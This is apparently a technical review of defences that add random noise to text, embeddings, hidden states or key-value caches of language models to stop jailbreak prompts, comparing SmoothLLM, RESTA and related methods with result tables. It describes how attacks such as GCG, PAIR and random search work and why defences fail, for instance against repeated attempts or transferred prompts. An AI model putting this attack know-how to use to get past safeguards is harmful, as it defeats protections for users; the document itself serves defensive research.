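# Random noise in hidden states and key-value caches as a defence of language models against adversarial prompts

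## What is perturbed, and what the defence should stop

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time, computing at each step which piece is likely to come next. Companies that turn these models into assistants train them to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions on building a bomb. This training, called alignment, works fairly well when a harmful request is stated plainly, but much less well when it is disguised. A jailbreak prompt is a harmful request that someone has rewritten or extended so that the model answers it.

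Several defences against jailbreak prompts add randomness while the model runs, without changing its trained weights. The hope is that a jailbreak prompt depends on one exact computation, so a small change will make it fail but leave the answer to an ordinary question much the same. These defences may add the randomness to the text of the prompt, to the hidden states (the vectors the model computes from the prompt), or to the key-value cache (the intermediate results the model stores and reuses as it writes).

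### One prompt on its way through the model

To process a prompt such as "How do I boil an egg?", software first splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then replaces each token with its embedding, a vector of several thousand numbers. At this stage, a given token has the same embedding in every prompt, regardless of context.

The embeddings pass through a stack of layers (32 of them in Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta). Each layer updates the vector at every token position, and the vector at one position after a given layer is a hidden state. Hidden states do depend on context, because of attention. From the hidden state at each position, a layer computes a query q, a key k and a value v. It compares the query at the current position with the keys of that position and all earlier ones, turns the results into weights that add up to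 one, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

weight of token i = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

output = Σᵢ (weight of token i) × vᵢ

Here d is the length of a key. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's hidden state into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The software picks the next token from those scores.

The model processes the whole prompt in one pass, called prefill, and then generates the answer token by token, called decoding. Each new token must attend to all earlier ones. The keys and values of those earlier tokens do not change, so the software stores them in a key-value (KV) cache instead of recomputing them. Prefill produces the first token of the answer. For every later token, the model can access the prompt only through the cache.

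A defender can add randomness at each stage. Noise on an embedding replaces e by e + σε, where ε is a vector of independent standard normal numbers and σ is the noise strength, which means little except relative to the size of the embedding. This noise carries through to every hidden state, and so to every cached key and value. Noise added to the prompt's hidden states after layer 20, for example, affects only later layers, so the keys and values of layers 1 to 20 stay clean. In the cache, a defender can add noise to stored entries, mask some of them or reorder them. Changing a key alters how much weight its token receives, and changing a value alters what that token contributes. Changing the cache only after prefill does not affect the first token of the answer, which matters because refusals tend to begin there.

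Most of the measured defences disturb the text or the embeddings. Evidence on deeper hidden states is thin and discouraging. *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared noise in the text, the embeddings and the hidden states, and found that hidden-state noise had to be very strong and seldom brought a refusal back. There seems to be no published test of random cache perturbation as a jailbreak defence. The nearest work concerns caches that engineers alter for other reasons, mainly to save memory.

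### Refusals and the prompts that defeat them

When given an undisguised harmful prompt, an aligned model normally refuses in its opening words, and those words influence the rest of the response. In *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, which introduced a noisy-embedding defence called RESTA, Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025) point out that a response starting with "Sure, this is" usually goes on to the harmful content, while one starting with "Sorry, but I cannot" usually continues to refuse.

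Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack from 2023, targets those opening words. It appends a string of tokens to the harmful request and uses the model's gradients to adjust the string until an accepting start becomes likely. The resulting string looks like gibberish. Alon and Kamfonas found that nearly 90% of GCG strings have a perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model) above 1,000, as cited in *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026). Random search (RS) uses no gradients. It combines a hand-written template with a suffix and changes a few neighbouring tokens in the suffix at a time.

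Other attacks produce readable prose. In PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), a second language model writes the disguise and revises it based on the target's reply. AutoDAN-Turbo works similarly but also builds a library of strategies. Few-shot attacks put invented examples of a compliant assistant before the real request, and an improved version, I-FSJ, adds the special tokens that normally mark the structure of a chat. People also write jailbreaks by hand, often as role-play, and share them on forums.

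The danger of an attack depends heavily on the target model. In *SoK*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran 13 attacks on ten models released up to 2025. One of the attacks, PAIR, succeeded on 14% of attempts against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 80% against Qwen3-235B. A defended model's attack success rate is therefore informative only when compared with the rate for the same model without the defence.

### What each side controls

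The defender here runs the model and can change vectors in the middle of the computation, which makes it a white-box defender in Xu and colleagues' terms. A company that rents access to someone else's model through an interface can edit the text of prompts but cannot add noise to hidden states or the cache.

The attacker controls only the prompt. A white-box attacker knows the weights and can compute gradients, as GCG requires. A black-box attacker can only send prompts and read the answers, perhaps after practising on a similar open model. Neither can retrain the target, dictate the first words of its answer, or see the random numbers that the defender draws. The result also depends considerably on whether the attacker knows that the defence exists and how often the attacker may send the same prompt, since the defender draws new random numbers for each attempt.

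### Measuring attacks and damage

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack prompts that obtain a harmful answer. With N attempts, and Sₖ equal to 1 if attempt k succeeds and 0 otherwise, ASR = (1/N) Σ Sₖ. The measured rate depends on how each study judges success. Some studies search the answer for stock refusal phrases, others have a second language model judge it, and a few have humans check a sample.

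A defence that returned nonsense to every prompt could achieve an ASR of zero, so researchers also measure how defences affect answers to harmless prompts. They often use AlpacaEval and IFEval. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, and a language model judges each answer against one from a reference model. The score is the share of comparisons won, corrected for judges' tendency to favour long answers. Hase and colleagues took their reference answers from Vicuna-13B, an open model derived from Llama 2. Undefended Vicuna-13B scored 61.5%, rather than the 50% expected when a model is compared with itself, so the useful measure is the drop from the undefended score. IFEval has 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a limit on length, and the score is the share of prompts whose requirements the answer meets. It checks form strictly but hardly measures the quality of the content.

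### Temperature, text edits and steering

Most assistants already behave randomly because they sample each token. After the model has computed its logits, the software divides them by the sampling temperature T and converts them to probabilities, so a higher T makes the choice more random. Suppose a jailbreak prompt has made the logit for an accepting first word 4.6 higher than the logit for a refusing one, and no other word is possible. The model then accepts with probability 99% at T = 1 and 91% at T = 2, and no temperature lowers the probability below 50%. Noise inside the model can change the gap of 4.6 itself, or reverse it. Hase and colleagues separated the effect of noise from that of sampling by always choosing the highest-scoring token.

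Random edits to the prompt's text are a closer analogue, and anyone with access to a model can make them. But they are coarser than noise on vectors, which can be made as small as one likes. Deleting "not" from a sentence changes its meaning far more than deleting "a", as Lin and colleagues observe, so the number of edited characters is a poor guide to how much the meaning has changed.

Steering, the third related method, adds a fixed vector to the hidden states to push every run towards refusal. Researchers usually compute this vector beforehand from the difference between the hidden states for prompts that the model refuses and those for prompts that it answers. Random noise has no preferred direction, so if it restores refusals, it must do so by disrupting the attack.

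### SmoothLLM

The idea of defending a chat model with random disturbances goes back largely to Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SMOOTHLLM*. All of the evidence on their method concerns edited text, none of it embeddings, hidden states or caches. They started from an observation about GCG. Its suffixes obtained harmful answers on 98% of attempts from Vicuna and 51% from Llama 2, but after random changes to a tenth of the suffix's characters the rate fell below 1% for some types of edit. (The text credits insertions and patches with this, the caption of the figure swaps.)

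SmoothLLM uses this fragility as a defence. It makes N copies of the incoming prompt and alters q per cent of the characters in each, by inserting random characters, replacing scattered characters with random ones, or overwriting one continuous patch. The edits can fall anywhere in the prompt because the defender does not know whether it contains an adversarial suffix, or where. The model answers every copy, and a judge function marks each answer as a jailbreak or not. The user receives an answer chosen at random from the majority group, so even a harmless prompt is answered from an altered copy.

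With swaps and more than six copies, GCG's success rate fell below 1% on both models. With only two copies and a tenth of the characters swapped, the rate on Vicuna fell from 98% to 13.9%, though patches left it at 39.8%. Against PAIR, whose prompts are readable, SmoothLLM roughly halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4. The defence requires N answers for each question and reduces quality somewhat. On PIQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday physical reasoning, editing 5% of the characters with N = 20 lowered Vicuna's accuracy from 77.4% to 71.9% and Llama 2's from 76.7% to 70.3%.

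Robey and colleagues also found that tests of such defences can overstate the attack success rate. The measured rate sometimes rose when they used few copies of the prompt and edited them heavily. The models were replying that the question was a series of unrelated words, and several common judges classify that reply as a jailbreak.

Later tests of SmoothLLM are harsher. Lin and colleagues ran it against newer attacks on three open models. Each table cell gives the percentage without the defence, then with it.

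| | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, GCG | 80 → 4 | 3 → 0 | 19 → 12 |
| ASR, RS | 89 → 68 | 90 → 0 | 85 → 72 |
| ASR, few-shot (I-FSJ) | 95 → 55 | 98 → 84 | 91 → 60 |
| ASR, PAIR | 69 → 55 | 0 → 0 | 31 → 25 |
| ASR, AutoDAN-Turbo | 75 → 52 | 31 → 24 | 60 → 53 |
| AlpacaEval | 61.5 → 27.8 | 53.2 → 14.1 | 68.7 → 17.2 |
| IFEval | 47.0 → 24.0 | 38.3 → 18.7 | 61.6 → 31.3 |

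The original finding holds for GCG on Vicuna. Elsewhere the protection is mostly partial, with random search on Llama 2 as the exception, and the damage to ordinary answers is severe. Hase and colleagues, who used ten copies and 10% swaps, got similar results on Vicuna. GCG's success rate fell from 94% to 7%, but PAIR's fell only from 84.1% to 65.8%. Their utility figures for Vicuna match those in the table to the decimal, so the two papers probably share one measurement. Both papers also propose a rival defence, so their results call for some caution. The losses on PIQA were unsurprisingly milder, because that test involved half as many edits and it is easier to pick one of two given options from garbled text than to write a good answer.

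Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, attribute the trouble to the garbled copies. These look like nothing in the model's training text, its behaviour on them is hard to predict, and it tends to refuse harmless requests. The fragility is also less clear-cut than it first appeared. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, varied the number of characters changed in GCG suffixes for Llama 2 and found that attack success declined gradually. Their fitted curve for swaps starts near 30%, passes 5% at about six changed characters and levels off just above 1%.

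Fluent prompts are harder to defend against. Pratap and colleagues collected 100 jailbreaks from more than 40 public sources, mostly role-play, personas and hypothetical scenarios, none of them adapted to the defence. They tested them on six open models of 14 to 35 billion parameters, using SmoothLLM with ten copies of each prompt and 10% of the characters swapped. The mean ASR was 13.33% without SmoothLLM and 15.17% with it. Four of the six models refused every prompt even without SmoothLLM, so the mean obscures the changes in the other two. Granite 4.1 went from 56% to 49%, a change well within chance, and Phi-4 went from 24% to 38%. Phi-4's rise would be significant at the usual 5% level if it were the only model tested, but it was one of six. Their explanation for the lack of benefit is that the harmful request lies in what the text means, and a role-play scenario with a tenth of its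 letters wrong is still the same scenario.

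## Why random noise might defeat an adversarial prompt

Noise could stop an attack in two ways. First, if a successful jailbreak prompt lies in a small region of possible inputs surrounded by ones the model refuses, a random perturbation will usually lead to a refusal. Second, many attackers find such prompts by trying a change, looking at the reply and keeping the change if it seems to help, and noise makes the reply a less reliable guide. An attacker who copies a finished prompt from a forum needs no feedback, so only the first mechanism can help against that attack.

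### The pocket hypothesis

GCG, PAIR and similar attack methods start with a request that the model refuses and revise it many times before the model complies. Lin and colleagues infer that most nearby prompts fail and that the successful ones occupy "small, isolated vulnerable regions". Disturbing a successful prompt should then make the model refuse again, whereas a harmless prompt has no earlier refusal to return to.

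This inference has a gap, because a long search shows only that successes are rare among the text prompts that the attack tries. Noise on embeddings almost always leads to points that correspond to no text, and the search gives little information about those points. A disturbed prompt can also fail without restoring the refusal, for instance when the model answers with gibberish.

Their scan of embedding noise only partly supports the hypothesis. They tried about 1,200 noise strengths on each prompt, expecting weak noise to change nothing, moderate noise to restore a refusal and strong noise to produce gibberish. The model refused every jailbreak prompt at some noise strength and never refused the harmless prompts. But refusals and unaffected answers alternated along the scale instead of forming separate bands, which suggests that a jailbreak prompt is surrounded by a mix of both rather than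 sitting in a single pocket of compliance. A defender therefore needs to know what share of the surrounding points produce refusals.

*Gradient Cuff* (2024), which proposed a jailbreak detector, tried earlier to map these surroundings. It plotted a measure of refusal for Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B while moving the embeddings along two random directions, once for harmless queries and once for GCG prompts. Each plot averages over a set of prompts, so it can show a general slope but not whether any single prompt sits in a pocket.

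### A simple model of the margin

A little arithmetic shows how much a pocket would help. Treat the start of the answer as a choice between complying and refusing, and let m be the number of logits by which complying leads when there is no noise. If the software always picks the higher score, a jailbreak prompt works when m is above zero. Now let noise change the lead by a normally distributed amount with mean −mu and standard deviation s. A positive mu means that noise pushes towards refusal on average, as it would in a pocket. The chance that one noisy run refuses is

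P(refusal) = Φ((mu − m)/s)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number falls below z. The table applies this formula to a jailbreak prompt with a lead of 1 and a harmless prompt with a lead of 5. It also gives the results for 11 independent runs under two rules: refuse if most runs refuse, or refuse if any run does.

| | One run refuses | Most of 11 refuse | At least one of 11 refuses |
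|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak, s = 2, mu = 0 | 31% | 9% | 98% |
| Jailbreak, s = 2, mu = 2 | 69% | 91% | over 99% |
| Jailbreak, s = 10, mu = 0 | 46% | 39% | over 99% |
| Harmless, s = 2, mu = 0 | 0.6% | under 0.1% | 7% |
| Harmless, s = 10, mu = 0 | 31% | 9% | 98% |

With mu = 0, a single noisy run stops the attack 31% of the time, but a majority vote over several runs loses most of that protection. Adding runs makes it worse, and with 101 runs the majority would almost never refuse. Voting amplifies whichever answer is already more common, so it helps only if the model refuses in most noisy runs of the attack. Certified radii, the guarantees that randomized smoothing can offer, depend on the same condition.

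Stronger noise does not solve this problem. As s grows with mu at zero, the chance of refusing the jailbreak prompt approaches 50% but never passes it, and the chance of refusing a harmless prompt moves towards 50% as well. At s = 10, the model refuses the harmless prompt exactly as often as it refused the jailbreak prompt at s = 2. Noise also weakens refusals of plain harmful prompts. With s = 2 and mu = 0, if refusing leads by 1 logit, one noisy run has a 31% chance of complying with a request that the model would otherwise always refuse.

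Rejecting a prompt if any run refuses looks much better in the first row. This rule needs no pocket, only that jailbreak prompts have smaller leads, relative to s, than harmless ones. Lin and colleagues' detector uses the same principle, searching for any noise that brings back a refusal. Their finding that such noise always exists for a jailbreak prompt is therefore compatible with mu = 0 and does not show that a vote would succeed. Chen (2025), in *Computational Safety for Generative AI*, describes this kind of detection in statistical terms. The defender disturbs an input, often with Gaussian noise, measures how far the model's internal representation moves, and compares that distance with a threshold. The drawback of the any-refusal rule is false alarms. Even the mild noise in the table would cause it to reject 7% of harmless prompts with a lead of 5, and the rate rises with every extra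 run.

### Where a push towards refusal could come from

Suppose the lead is a linear function w·x + b of the vector x that receives the noise. Adding noise σε changes the lead by σ(w·ε), which has mean zero and standard deviation σ|w|. Mu is then zero at every noise strength, so zero-mean noise cannot make refusal the majority answer when the decision is linear.

Curvature can change this. For small noise, the average change in the lead is roughly

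(σ²/2) × (sum of the lead's second derivatives in all directions)

Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, show how large such a shift can be, using a function that adds up the squares of d numbers. The function equals zero at the origin, but adding noise with standard deviation σ to each number raises its average to dσ². For an image with 150,528 values and σ = 0.01, the average is about 15, even though each value has moved by only about 0.01.

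Their function curves upwards, however, so noise raises it. If the lead curved the same way, noise would increase it and the model would comply more often. Noise favours refusal only if the lead curves downwards around the jailbreak prompt, as it does around a peak. An attacker who optimises a prompt climbs towards a peak, which is a reasonable argument for a positive mu. But GCG climbs by swapping whole tokens, and the best available token need not sit at a peak among the continuous vectors around it, so the sign of mu has to be measured.

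There is some reason to expect a small mu for hidden states. Arditi and colleagues found a single direction that controls refusal in 13 open chat models, according to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026). Steering a model along this direction makes it refuse harmless prompts, and removing the component along it stops the model from refusing harmful ones. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports a related result for jailbreak prompts. A linear probe (a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector) trained on the hidden state of the last input token separated successful from failed jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.971 to 0.976, depending on the layer. This means it ranked a random success above a random failure about 97% of the time.

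A probe shows only that a line can separate the outcomes, so the model's own decision may not be linear. If the decision is nearly linear at that depth, though, noise there would leave the average lead unchanged. Noise would also be an inefficient way to move the lead. A hidden state in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 numbers, so random noise of strength σ has a total length of about 64σ but typically moves the state by only σ along any one direction. Both points fit the finding of Lin and colleagues that noise on the embeddings works better than noise on the hidden states of a middle layer. Embedding noise passes through every layer before it reaches the refusal direction, so its effect on the lead can be more curved. Nobody seems to have measured mu for noise in the key-value cache.

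The model also assumes that the opening of the answer settles the outcome. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same simplification and checks it. It compared harmful requests that a language model had refused with jailbreak versions that had worked, and counted how often both answers began with the same word. This happened in 102 of 1,018 cases for a Llama model (10.0%) and 82 of 1,504 for Gemma-2 (5.5%), so the first word usually distinguishes the two outcomes. The exceptions cluster in a few jailbreak methods, for which a margin at the first token would be a poor guide to the outcome.

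### Spoiling the attacker's feedback

The idea of using noise to disrupt an attacker's search comes from work on image classifiers, which return a label and often a score for each possible label. An attacker who can only send queries changes the pixels slightly, requests new scores and keeps the change if the correct label's lead has shrunk. After a few thousand rounds the classifier mislabels the picture, though it looks much the same to a person. If the classifier adds fresh noise at every query, the attacker compares two noisy scores and sometimes keeps a change that doesn't help the attack or discards one that does.

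In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) proved that when noise is added to pixels, the chance that an attacker misjudges a step is at most 2Lσ√d/|h|, where L limits how fast the score can change, σ is the size of the noise, d is the number of pixel values and h is the true effect of the step. This suggests that the size of the noise relative to the attacker's step is what matters, but an upper bound cannot guarantee that noise will mislead an attacker. Consistent with this, one attack on small images almost never failed in their experiments when noise and step were both 0.01. Attackers can therefore take larger steps, although these make the search cruder. Raising the step from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rates of two attacks from about 5% to 22.8% and 25.7%.

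Noise can disturb an attack more than it disturbs ordinary use because many attacks make most of their queries near the boundary between two labels. Byun and colleagues measured how often pixel noise changed the label on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. At σ = 0.01, it changed about 25% of the labels for attackers' queries but only 2.1% of those for clean images. At σ = 0.001, the figures were 22% and 0.2%. On ImageNet, which has larger images, noise with σ = 0.01 cut the average success rate of six attacks from 87.9% to 10.0% after 20,000 queries, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 76.13% to 75.47%.

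### Noise inside image classifiers

Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, moved the noise from the pixels to the hidden layers. Their theorem concerns an attacker who tries random steps of typical size a and keeps those that seem to help. It says that the probability of a wrong choice rises with

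r = 2 × (σ²/a²) × (G_h²/G_x²)

where G_h is the size of the gradient of the attacker's objective at the noisy layer, and G_x is its size at the input. If the network is roughly linear over such small distances, the probability is arctan(√r)/π. That gives 25% at r = 1 and 40% at r = 9, and it can never exceed 50%, where the attacker might as well toss a coin. Beyond a certain strength, extra noise costs accuracy and barely confuses the attacker any further.

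To compare hidden noise fairly with pixel noise, Nguyen and colleagues adjusted both until accuracy on clean images fell by about the same amount. They then measured the share of images that the classifier still labelled correctly after an attack. One of the attacks, Square, repaints random square patches of the image. After 10,000 queries, it reduced VGG19, a convolutional network, to 0.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Pixel noise raised this to 27.1% and hidden noise to 58.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 96.3% to 94.9% in both cases. The advantage of hidden noise was much smaller elsewhere. On ImageNet, VGG19 scored 22.2% with hidden noise and 17.8% with pixel noise, and the transformer DeiT scored 69.1% and 67.2%. For some pairs of model and attack, pixel noise did slightly better.

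The best layer for the noise depended on the network. With noise of one fixed strength in a single layer, the transformer ViT kept 77.3% accuracy after 1,000 queries of Square when the noise was in layer 1, 75.3% at layer 4, 65.8% at layer 8 and 48.3% at layer 11. VGG19 kept 56.7% at layer 1, 52.5% at layer 4, 63.0% at layer 12 and 50.6% at layer 15. Nguyen and colleagues attribute these differences to G_h, since noise has more effect where the gradient is large. This explanation fits ViT well but VGG19 less well, because layer 15 had the second-largest gradient of the four and the lowest accuracy. They do not give clean accuracy for each layer in this comparison, so some of the more protective layers may also have reduced accuracy on ordinary images more.

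### AdvFooler and text classifiers

*Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to text, in a defence called AdvFooler. The paper uses it to defend BERT and RoBERTa, two small transformers, on classifying news by topic (AG News) and film reviews by sentiment (IMDB). The attacks first rank the words in a text by importance, removing or masking each word in turn to see how far the correct label's score drops. They then replace the most important words, usually with synonyms, until the label changes.

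AdvFooler adds fresh noise to the hidden states at every query, which scrambles the attacker's ranking of words by importance. If the noise is small, each importance score is normally distributed around its true value, and its variance grows with the square of σ and of the gradients at the noisy layer. In one news text, the most important word was "Airlines", but with noise it appeared to be "Yesterday". An attacker who trusts the noisy ranking uses queries on words that hardly affect the label.

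The table gives results for TextFooler, one of three attacks in the main tests. Each cell shows the value without AdvFooler, then with it.

| | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, AG News | 95.1 → 93.7 | 36.8 → 50.1 | 317 → 701 |
| RoBERTa, AG News | 95.1 → 94.2 | 41.0 → 53.3 | 336 → 717 |
| BERT, IMDB | 92.1 → 91.9 | 11.9 → 49.1 | 439 → 2,759 |
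| RoBERTa, IMDB | 93.2 → 92.7 | 11.4 → 63.7 | 456 → 3,255 |

Hoang and colleagues chose the strongest noise that lowered clean accuracy by at most one percentage point. (For BERT on AG News they report a loss of 0.53 points, but the accuracies they print differ by 1.47.) Noise beyond a certain strength lowered both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. AdvFooler runs the model once per query, so it added 2.6% to the running time on IMDB. Two defences that vote over many altered copies of the text took more than 20 times as long as the undefended model.

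Placement also mattered a great deal here. On AG News, noise in an early layer protected better than noise in a late one, and noise in every layer protected best. On IMDB, Hoang and colleagues also varied which vectors received the noise. Against TextFooler, BERT kept 27.8% accuracy with noise on the input embeddings, 30.2% with noise on the attention outputs of all tokens, and 49.1% with noise on the attention output of one special token. Clean accuracy was also highest in the last case. BERT uses this token's final hidden state to choose the label. A chat model has no exact equivalent of this token. The last position of the prompt comes closest, but its final hidden state determines only the first token of the answer.

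### From classifiers to chat models

These results do not transfer directly to jailbreaks, partly because the two fields count success differently. Nguyen and colleagues count an altered image as a success only if the classifier's average output over the noise is wrong. In a test where the attacker saw only labels, Hoang and colleagues ran each altered text five times and took the most common label. Under either rule, a single wrong output does not count as a success. But someone who wants instructions for a weapon needs to get them only once. If each noisy run refuses 69% of the time, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is still about 98%.

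A generator also makes many more decisions than a classifier, which chooses one label per query and usually keeps it when its scores change slightly. A chat model chooses hundreds of tokens, and each choice influences the later ones. If noise changed the chosen token just 1% of the time at each step, about 95% of 300-token answers would contain at least one change. Many changes would be harmless, such as one synonym for another, but others could lead to a very different answer. A one-point loss in classification accuracy therefore gives little idea of what the same noise would do to a written answer. The extra decisions can also help the defender, because a model that has started to comply may still stop and refuse. A margin for the first token does not capture this.

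By Qin and colleagues' reasoning, noise should mislead an attack less when the attack's steps are large compared with the noise. The attacks on images had to stay within a small distance of the original picture, and those on text could replace at most 30% of the words on AG News and 10% on IMDB. A jailbreak prompt doesn't have to resemble an original. PAIR can rewrite the whole prompt after each reply, which is a very large step compared with slight noise on the embeddings. PAIR also uses a full answer instead of comparing two scores, so even a noisy refusal may contain a hint about what to try next. Random search is closer to the image attacks because it makes small edits to a suffix.

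Noise that spoils an attacker's feedback does not protect against an attack prepared elsewhere. An attacker can run GCG on an open model, without noise, and send only the finished prompt to the target. Qin and colleagues leave such transferred attacks out of their study, and Byun and colleagues do not expect their noise to stop them. Hoang and colleagues did not test transferred attacks or an attacker who averages over repeated queries to remove the noise.

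The two mechanisms call for different designs and different tests. If noise works because small perturbations of a jailbreak prompt mostly lead to refusal, a defender should take a majority vote over many noisy runs to make refusal more certain. But if noise works by confusing the attacker's search, the defender should return the result of a single run, because a majority vote gives the attacker a clearer signal, as Qin and colleagues point out. Replaying a fixed set of finished jailbreak prompts against a noisy model can show whether perturbing them mostly leads to refusal, but testing whether noise hinders the attacker requires running the search against the noisy model itself.

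## Adding noise to embeddings and hidden states

A defender who adds noise inside a chat model must choose which layer, tokens and dimensions receive it, as well as its direction, its strength and when to redraw it. The defender must also choose how to combine several noisy runs into one decision. Two studies have worked through most of these choices, and both settled on embeddings. Hase and colleagues built RESTA, which votes over noisy copies of the prompt. Lin and colleagues built a detector that searches for a disturbance that will make the model refuse. There is much less evidence on hidden states, and some of it comes from work with other aims.

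### Layer, tokens and dimensions

A defender who adds noise to hidden states has to choose both a layer and a point inside it, because each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part that both add their output to the hidden state. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026), which does not propose a defence, applied either Gaussian noise or dropout to the outputs of both parts in every layer. Dropout sets each number to zero with probability p and multiplies the remaining ones by 1/(1 − p), which keeps the average unchanged. It disturbs large numbers more than small ones, while Gaussian noise of a fixed σ disturbs them all equally.

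RESTA adds noise to every token of the user's message. It leaves the system prompt and the chat template's markers clean because the attacker cannot change them. Lin and colleagues perturbed only a few tokens and compared four ways of choosing them: the last token of the prompt, the three words that a language model considered most harmful, the words that set up a fictional scenario, and random tokens. Perturbing the last token worked best. Perturbing the harmful words worked about as well as perturbing random ones, which suggests that a jailbreak does not depend on a few dangerous words. The final detector perturbs the last token and some random ones.

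Over successive layers, attention gathers information about the whole prompt at the last position, so noise on the last token enters where the model forms its summary of the request. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), which detects harmful prompts from hidden states, gives some support for this. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, its detector had an F1 score (which combines missed attacks and false alarms) of 86.3 with the last token's hidden state, 84.1 with the average over all tokens and 80.6 with the first token's. The gaps are small, and the first token's score is surprisingly high given that its hidden state cannot reflect anything that comes after it. Attackers can also choose which token comes last, which is a problem for a defender who relies on it. Adding 200 harmless tokens to the end of the jailbreak prompts lowered the last-token score to 81.5.

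The choice of dimensions seems to matter little. Lin and colleagues added noise to one randomly chosen dimension of the embedding and found no dimension that had more effect than the others. Adding noise to 5, 10 or 20 dimensions at once brought no improvement, so their detector changes only one.

### Direction and strength

Hase and colleagues suspected that much of a token's meaning lies in the direction of its embedding, so they compared noise that changes the direction with noise that mostly changes the length. Let e be the embedding, u = e/|e| the vector of length 1 that points the same way, and z a vector of independent normal numbers with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The four types are:

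- Isotropic: e + z
- Hard directional: e + z₁u, where z₁ is a single random number
- Soft directional: e + z ⊙ u, where ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry
- Orthogonal: e + z − (u·z)u

Isotropic noise can point in any direction. Orthogonal noise is isotropic noise with the part along the embedding e removed. Soft directional noise changes each entry of e in proportion to that entry's size. Hard directional noise only stretches or shrinks e, unless z₁ falls below −|e|, which reverses the embedding's direction. If an embedding had length 1, noise with σ = 1 would reverse it 16% of the time.

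Llama models and their derivatives, such as Vicuna, rescale every vector to a standard size before the attention part of each layer. When hard noise stretches an embedding, the input to the first attention step therefore stays the same, and the noise only changes how much the original token counts relative to what the layers add to it. Reversing an embedding does change that input. Hard noise may thus preserve the meaning of most tokens and badly damage a few.

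The values of σ for the four types are not directly comparable. Isotropic noise acts on all 5,120 numbers of the embedding, so its typical total length is about 72σ, while the typical length of hard and soft noise is σ itself. Against GCG on Vicuna-13B, isotropic and orthogonal noise took the attack success rate from near its undefended level to 0% as σ rose from 0.01 to 0.04. The same drop occurred from 0.2 to 1.2 for hard noise and from 0.5 to 2.5 for soft noise. Measured by length, the isotropic range becomes 0.7 to 2.9 and the hard and soft ranges stay the same, so a thirtyfold difference in σ mostly disappears. By this measure, hard noise stopped the attack with the smallest change. A complete comparison would also require the lengths of the embeddings, which Hase and colleagues do not give.

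### How RESTA produces an answer

RESTA follows Hase and colleagues' algorithm:

1. The software makes ten copies of the prompt's embeddings and adds independent noise to the user's tokens in each.
2. The model computes the logits for the next token from each copy and picks the highest-scoring token.
3. The software takes the most common of the ten picks as the next token of the answer and appends its clean embedding to every copy.
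4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the answer has 20 tokens.
5. The model writes the rest in the ordinary way, from the clean prompt and those 20 tokens.

Each copy keeps the same noise for every token. Drawing new noise for each token would take a lot of computation, because the prompt's cached keys and values depend on the noise, so the model would have to process the prompt again after every draw.

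RESTA votes on each token, so it doesn't need the judge that Robey and colleagues' SmoothLLM uses to sort the complete answers it votes on. The most common token wins, even without a majority. If four copies start with "Sure", three with "I" and three with "Sorry", the answer starts with "Sure", even if the other six copies were all about to refuse. Every copy then has to continue from "Sure".

Voting only on the opening reduces computation. For an answer of 300 tokens, the model computes 200 tokens for the first 20 positions and 280 for the rest, or 480 in total, compared with 3,000 if it voted throughout. The model also has to process the prompt ten times with noise and once without, which can account for most of the computation when the prompt is long and the answer short.

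Step 5 gives the model the intact jailbreak prompt again, so the defence depends on whether the opening of an answer determines the rest. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) give some reason to doubt this in *TrajGuard*. They tracked how hidden states changed while models wrote harmful answers to jailbreak prompts. In Vicuna-7B, the states moved towards a region typical of harmful requests almost immediately, but in Llama-2-7B this took more than 37 tokens on average, by which time a vote on the first 20 tokens would have ended. Hase and colleagues judged answers of up to 150 tokens, so their tests could catch answers that turned harmful soon after the vote, but not much later.

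### RESTA's results

Hase and colleagues tested RESTA on ready-made attack prompts from JailbreakBench, a public collection. They used 100 prompts each for GCG and random search (RS) and 82 for PAIR. Llama-3-70B judged whether each answer was safe, without seeing the request. The table also includes a variant that keeps the token vote and the 20-token limit but edits characters instead of adding noise to embeddings. All figures are percentages.

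| Model and attack | Defence | ASR | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B, GCG | None | 94 | 61.5 | 47 |
| | SmoothLLM | 7 | 27.8 | 24 |
| | Character edits with token vote | 44 | 47.5 | 31.4 |
| | RESTA, hard noise, σ = 0.8 | 9 | 57.7 | 31.4 |
| | RESTA, hard noise, σ = 1.0 | 2 | 50.3 | 27.5 |
| Vicuna-13B, PAIR | None | 84.1 | 61.5 | 47 |
| | SmoothLLM | 65.8 | 27.8 | 24 |
| | Character edits with token vote | 63.4 | 46.1 | 32.3 |
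| | RESTA, hard noise, σ = 0.4 | 50 | 60.5 | 44.4 |
| | RESTA, hard noise, σ = 1.0 | 30.4 | 50.3 | 27.5 |
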